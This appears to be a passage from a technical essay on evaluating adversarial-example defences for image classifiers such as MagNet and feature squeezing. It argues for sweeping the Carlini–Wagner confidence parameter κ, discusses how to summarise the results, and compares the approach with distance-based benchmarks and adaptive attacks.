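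The parameter κ also differs from a distance budget because it sets a minimum lead, while a budget sets a maximum distance. An attacker with a budget of 2.0 may use only 1.0, so a larger budget can't make a well-run attack less successful. Carlini and colleagues treat any such fall in success as a sign that the attack is flawed. But an attack at κ = 40 must reach a lead of at least 40, even if a lead of 15 would have got past the defence. Its success rate can therefore fall as κ rises, even when the attack works perfectly.

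An average over confidence levels depends on which levels the tester includes, so averaging doesn't solve the problem. In Hsu and colleagues' results for MagNet on CIFAR-10, mean accuracy against the Carlini–Wagner attack is 62.7% over κ = 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. Adding their results at κ = 60 and 80 raises the mean to 71.5%, though the defence's accuracy at κ = 20 is still 48.0%.

An average across confidence levels can also differ from the detection rate at every level tested. At a false positive rate of 5%, the Mahalanobis detector that Yang and colleagues tested caught 10% of attacks at κ = 0 and 90% at κ = 50. The mean of those two rates is 50%, but the detector caught 14% of attacks on their mixture of levels from 1 to 29. They chose that mixture so that the model would classify adversarial images with about the same confidence as clean ones, and an attacker has no reason to do the same.

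### A procedure for the sweep

The following steps combine the better habits of the existing studies:

1. Set the detector's thresholds on clean images, before making any attacks.
2. Attack the undefended classifier at κ = 0 and then at higher levels, in small steps.
3. Stop when the images are no longer valid attacks or when the curve has become flat.
4. Plot defence accuracy for the detector alone, the reformer alone and both together.
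5. Give the distance at every level.
6. Repeat the sweep with an attack that minimises a different norm.
7. Add an adaptive attack.

The tester sets the thresholds before the sweep because someone who has already seen the curve could adjust a threshold to remove the dip for that particular attack. Meng and Chen set aside 5,000 clean images for setting thresholds. Their false positive rate of 0.1% on MNIST therefore corresponds to five images, and the true rate could easily be half or double that. It would help to use a larger set and to measure the final rate on clean images that were not used to set the threshold. Carlini and colleagues also ask for a curve showing how clean accuracy changes with the threshold. For a sweep over κ, the simplest equivalent is to repeat the sweep at two or three false positive rates.

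The narrower the weak range, the smaller the steps should be. In the linear example, attacks on an image with a clean margin of 6 succeed only when κ is between 14 and 18. Testing at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 would miss this range and give the defence a perfect score. Steps of 5, which Lu and colleagues used against MagNet, would include 15, which falls within the range. Starting with coarse steps and then adding levels around the defence's lowest score needs fewer tests, but can still miss a narrow weak range. The step size should also suit the scale of the network's logits. A third of the typical clean margin, or 2 logits in this example, would be a reasonable start.

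At the upper end of the confidence range, someone has to look at the images to check that they are still readable. Carlini and colleagues give some outer limits on the distortion. An L∞ change of 0.5 can turn any image solid grey, and the median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest image of a different digit is below 9. Many images will become unreadable well before these limits.

A flat curve is a good reason to stop raising κ only if the attack still works on the undefended classifier. At very high κ the optimiser may find no image with the required lead, and counting those failures as successes for the defence inflates its score. Suppose the attack reaches the required lead on 70 of 100 images and the defence stops 35 of those 70. Its accuracy is 50% on the 70 successful attacks, but 65% if the 30 failures are also counted as successes for the defence. The report should state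 how many images reached the required lead at each level.

### Separate curves for the detector and the reformer

Lu and colleagues plotted four curves for each version of MagNet: no defence, the detector alone, the reformer alone, and both. The linear example shows why this is worth the space. With equal numbers of images at clean margins of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the same detector and reformer as before, the results are:

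| κ | Detector alone | Reformer alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| 10 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 15 | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 20 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 25 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The combined curve does not distinguish right answers from refusals. The combined score is 50% at both κ = 10 and κ = 20, but at κ = 10 the system gives the right answer for half of the images. At κ = 20, it gives no right answers and refuses half of the images.

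The separate curves also show what to fix. Here the detector has no effect until κ exceeds 15, so a lower threshold would help at the weakest level but cause some more false alarms.

The same habit is useful for a detector made of several tests. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a CIFAR-10 detector with two component tests and measures each one at ten L∞ budgets from 0.01 to 0.1. As the budget grows, one test generally improves while the other often gets worse, and the combined score changes more smoothly than either. A tester who looked only at the combined score would miss these opposing changes.

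### Distances and norms

Reporting the average distance at each confidence level makes results from different networks comparable. At κ = 10, Sharma and Chen's untargeted Carlini–Wagner attack needed about seven times as much L2 distance on MNIST as on CIFAR-10, so robustness at κ = 10 is a quite different achievement on each dataset. The average should cover every image on which the attack fooled the undefended classifier. If it covers only the examples that also got past the defence, each level's average comes from a different set of images.

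An ordinary robustness curve presents the same data more neatly. For each image, the tester records the smallest distance at which any level of the sweep got past the complete defence, and then plots, for each distance d, the share of images whose smallest distance exceeds d. The curve never rises as d grows, and it doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. The plot against κ is still worth keeping, because it shows whether detection or repair has failed.

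Testing a defence under one norm is not enough. Lu and colleagues concluded from MagNet's failure against the elastic-net attack that future defences should be tested against both L1 and L2 attacks. Carlini and colleagues suggest starting with the elastic-net attack for L1, the Carlini–Wagner attack for L2 and PGD for L∞. With PGD, the tester varies the distance budget instead of κ.

More recent evidence supports this. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers under four norms. The classifier ranked first under L∞ was 13th under L0 (the number of altered pixels), 14th under L1 and 16th under L2.

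### Three summaries of the same sweep

Readers will want a single number, and there are at least three candidates. Let s(x, κ) be 1 if the attack on image x at level κ gets past the defence, and 0 if it doesn't. The summaries are:

- mean over levels: 1 − mean over κ of (mean over x of s(x, κ))
- worst level: 1 − maximum over κ of (mean over x of s(x, κ))
- worst case for each image: 1 − mean over x of (maximum over κ of s(x, κ))

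Suppose a tester attacks 100 images at three confidence levels, and the attack succeeds on 20 images at the low level, 45 at the middle and 25 at the high.

| Summary | What the attacker does | Defence accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over levels | picks a level at random | 70% |
| Worst level | uses the best single level for every image | 55% |
| Worst case for each image | tries all three levels on every image | between 10% and 55% |

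The last figure depends on whether the attack succeeds on the same images at each level. If the successes never overlap, the attack succeeds on 20 + 45 + 25 = 90 images, and accuracy is 10%. If every image it succeeds on at the low or high level is also one it succeeds on at the middle level, the total is only 45 images and accuracy is 55%. If the successes are statistically independent, accuracy is 0.80 × 0.55 × 0.75, or 33%. The tester can't tell which is right from the three success rates alone, and so has to record the results for each image.

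Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring each image against the most effective attack on it, but note that in practice the strongest single attack often gives nearly the same result. In the linear example, the four kinds of image in the table above are vulnerable over nested ranges of κ, so the attack at κ = 16 succeeds on every image that an attack at any level can beat, and the last two summaries are both 25%.

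The ranges of κ in which images are vulnerable may not overlap if the images also differ in how many logits the attack gains per unit of distance. An image with a clean margin of 2 and a gain of 5 is vulnerable from κ = 4.7 to 10, while one with a clean margin of 6 and a gain of 9 is vulnerable from 14 to 15.6. An attacker can beat both images with two tries at different confidence levels, but not with one.

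The right summary depends on how the attacker can use the system. An attacker with a copy of the defence can try every level in private and submit only the image that works, so the figure for each image applies. An attacker without a copy has to experiment on the live system, where rejections might raise an alarm. Even so, starting at κ = 0 and working upwards is a good strategy. In the linear example, with a clean margin of 6 and steps of 2, the reformer repairs the first eight attempts and the system gives the correct answer each time. The ninth attempt, at κ = 16, succeeds, and the detector rejects none of the nine.

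The mean across κ measures how well a defence performs against an attacker who picks κ at random and doesn't learn from the results. That attacker is unlikely to be the main concern in any setting.

Sample size affects the precision of both worst-case figures. With 100 images, a success rate of 45% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and with 1,000 images about 1.6. The highest of many noisy rates also tends to be too high, so the tester should run the worst level again on fresh images. The figure for each image can only fall as the tester adds levels, so it is comparable between two defences only if the tester used the same number of levels, with similar spacing, for both.

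### What guides and benchmarks ask for

Researchers have recommended full curves for years, but these plot accuracy against distance rather than confidence. Carlini and colleagues ask for a curve that continues until the attack succeeds on every image. Scionis and colleagues cite guides that recommend the same thing, including Biggio and Roli's 2018 survey, *Wild Patterns*.

Common benchmarks are less demanding. RobustBench, a widely used public ranking of robust classifiers, scores each classifier at a single distance budget using AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Scionis and colleagues recomputed such rankings at ten budgets. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved by at least five places, and under L∞ all ten ImageNet classifiers moved by at least two.

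Comparing classifiers at a single budget can mislead. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 classifier gets 71% of attacked images right and another gets 59%, but their accuracy curves cross at a larger budget. The second classifier scores slightly higher, 60.4% against 59.5%, on an index that compares the area under each classifier's curve with the best available at every distance. Scionis and colleagues propose this index as a better basis for ranking, but they warn that the area under a curve doesn't show whether a defence is weak against small changes or large ones. A mean over κ has the same drawback.

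Other recent work also varies or measures distance. *SDM* (2026), which introduces a new attack, reports results for L∞ budgets from 4/255 to 24/255 and L2 budgets from 0.5 to 3.0. In one of its tests, PGD's success rate rises from 31.5% at the smallest L∞ budget to 99.4% at the largest. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) uses AttackBench to score attacks by how close they come to the smallest change that any attack found.

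None of these guides and benchmarks includes a sweep over confidence. The checklist by Carlini and colleagues mentions high-confidence examples only as a way to test transfer. The sweeps over κ come mainly from the 2017–2019 studies of MagNet, feature squeezing and trained detectors.

A report on a classifier with no separate defence can reasonably leave out κ. Any misclassification counts as a success, so a higher κ adds no information. The tester can run an attack that finds the smallest change to each image at κ = 0, then sort the images by distance to get the whole distance curve.

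This reasoning fails when the tester attacks an undefended classifier and then passes the adversarial examples to a detector and a reformer. All the examples are then close to a class boundary, where repair works best. Sorting them by distance still produces a plausible curve, but all its points come from attacks run at κ = 0.

Running the attack on the complete defence would avoid this, if the attack can follow the defence's gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks can't faithfully test defences that hide their gradients or contain steps without usable ones. The rounding in feature squeezing is such a step. Distance benchmarks therefore work poorly on the defences for which confidence matters most.

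### Is the sweep worth the cost?

A full sweep of κ takes a lot of computation. At each κ, Lu and colleagues ran nine rounds of the search for the weight c, with 1,000 steps per round. Each step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, so each κ takes 18,000 passes per image. For one setting of one attack, that adds up to 162,000 passes per image for their nine levels on MNIST and 378,000 for their 21 levels on CIFAR-10. The largest set of attacks that Scionis and colleagues propose covers the whole distance curve for one norm in 12,000 passes per image.

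A tester could avoid much of this computation by making a single example at the highest confidence level and checking the defence at 50 points between it and the original image, which needs no further optimisation. In the linear model, all the Carlini–Wagner examples for an image are on one straight line from the original, and the one for κ = 10 is 16/26 of the way to the one for κ = 20. Real networks are not linear and these points won't be the smallest possible changes, so this method can find a weakness but can't rule one out. The results would at least show at which confidence levels to run the full attack.

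Scionis and colleagues save time by stopping early, which also works when testing a defence across confidence levels. The worst-case figure for each image can only fall as more levels are tested, so if a new defence scores below an older one's completed sweep after three levels, it will still be below it at the end. This doesn't hold for the mean, which later levels can raise.

κ is an arbitrary unit, so two defences should not be ranked by the κ at which they fail. This doesn't undermine the sweep, which uses κ only to generate attacks of increasing strength and compares the results by distance.

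Two levels of κ can differ more in effect than two named attacks. For example, MagNet stopped most elastic-net attacks on MNIST at κ = 0 but very few at κ = 15. Reporting a sweep of κ therefore does not have to mean filling a table with nearly identical attacks, which Carlini and colleagues warn against.

The more serious objection is that an adaptive attack makes all of this unnecessary. Carlini and colleagues see "no justification" for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in their 2017 study of ten detectors only to show that some of the detectors failed even against it, and they now regret not saying so clearly.

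If an adaptive attack beats a defence on every image with small changes, the tester can stop there. Sweeping the confidence levels is useful when the adaptive attack fails, because the failure may be due to a strong defence or a badly designed attack.

Designing a good adaptive attack takes time and skill. Tramèr and colleagues read each paper for possible weaknesses, studied the code, wrote a new loss function, ran the attack, and then used what they had learned to try again. Two teams could easily get different results, and neither could be sure when to stop. A sweep across confidence levels follows a fixed procedure, so another group can repeat it exactly.

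The sweep can also be used to check the adaptive attack. Carlini and colleagues ask testers to confirm that the adaptive attack does better than every other attack on each image. If an oblivious attack at any confidence level succeeds on an image where the adaptive attack fails, or succeeds with a smaller change than the adaptive attack made, the adaptive attack needs more work. Feature squeezing on MNIST is a likely case, because the informed attack made larger changes on average than Sharma and Chen's oblivious attack at κ = 40.

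An adaptive attack often has its own κ. Carlini and Wagner used a small one against MagNet because their copies of it were imperfect. An attacker with the exact parameters could set κ to 0, while one with poorer copies would need a larger κ and would have to change the image more. Repeating the adaptive attack at several values of κ would show how much more an attacker has to change the image when the defender keeps those parameters secret.
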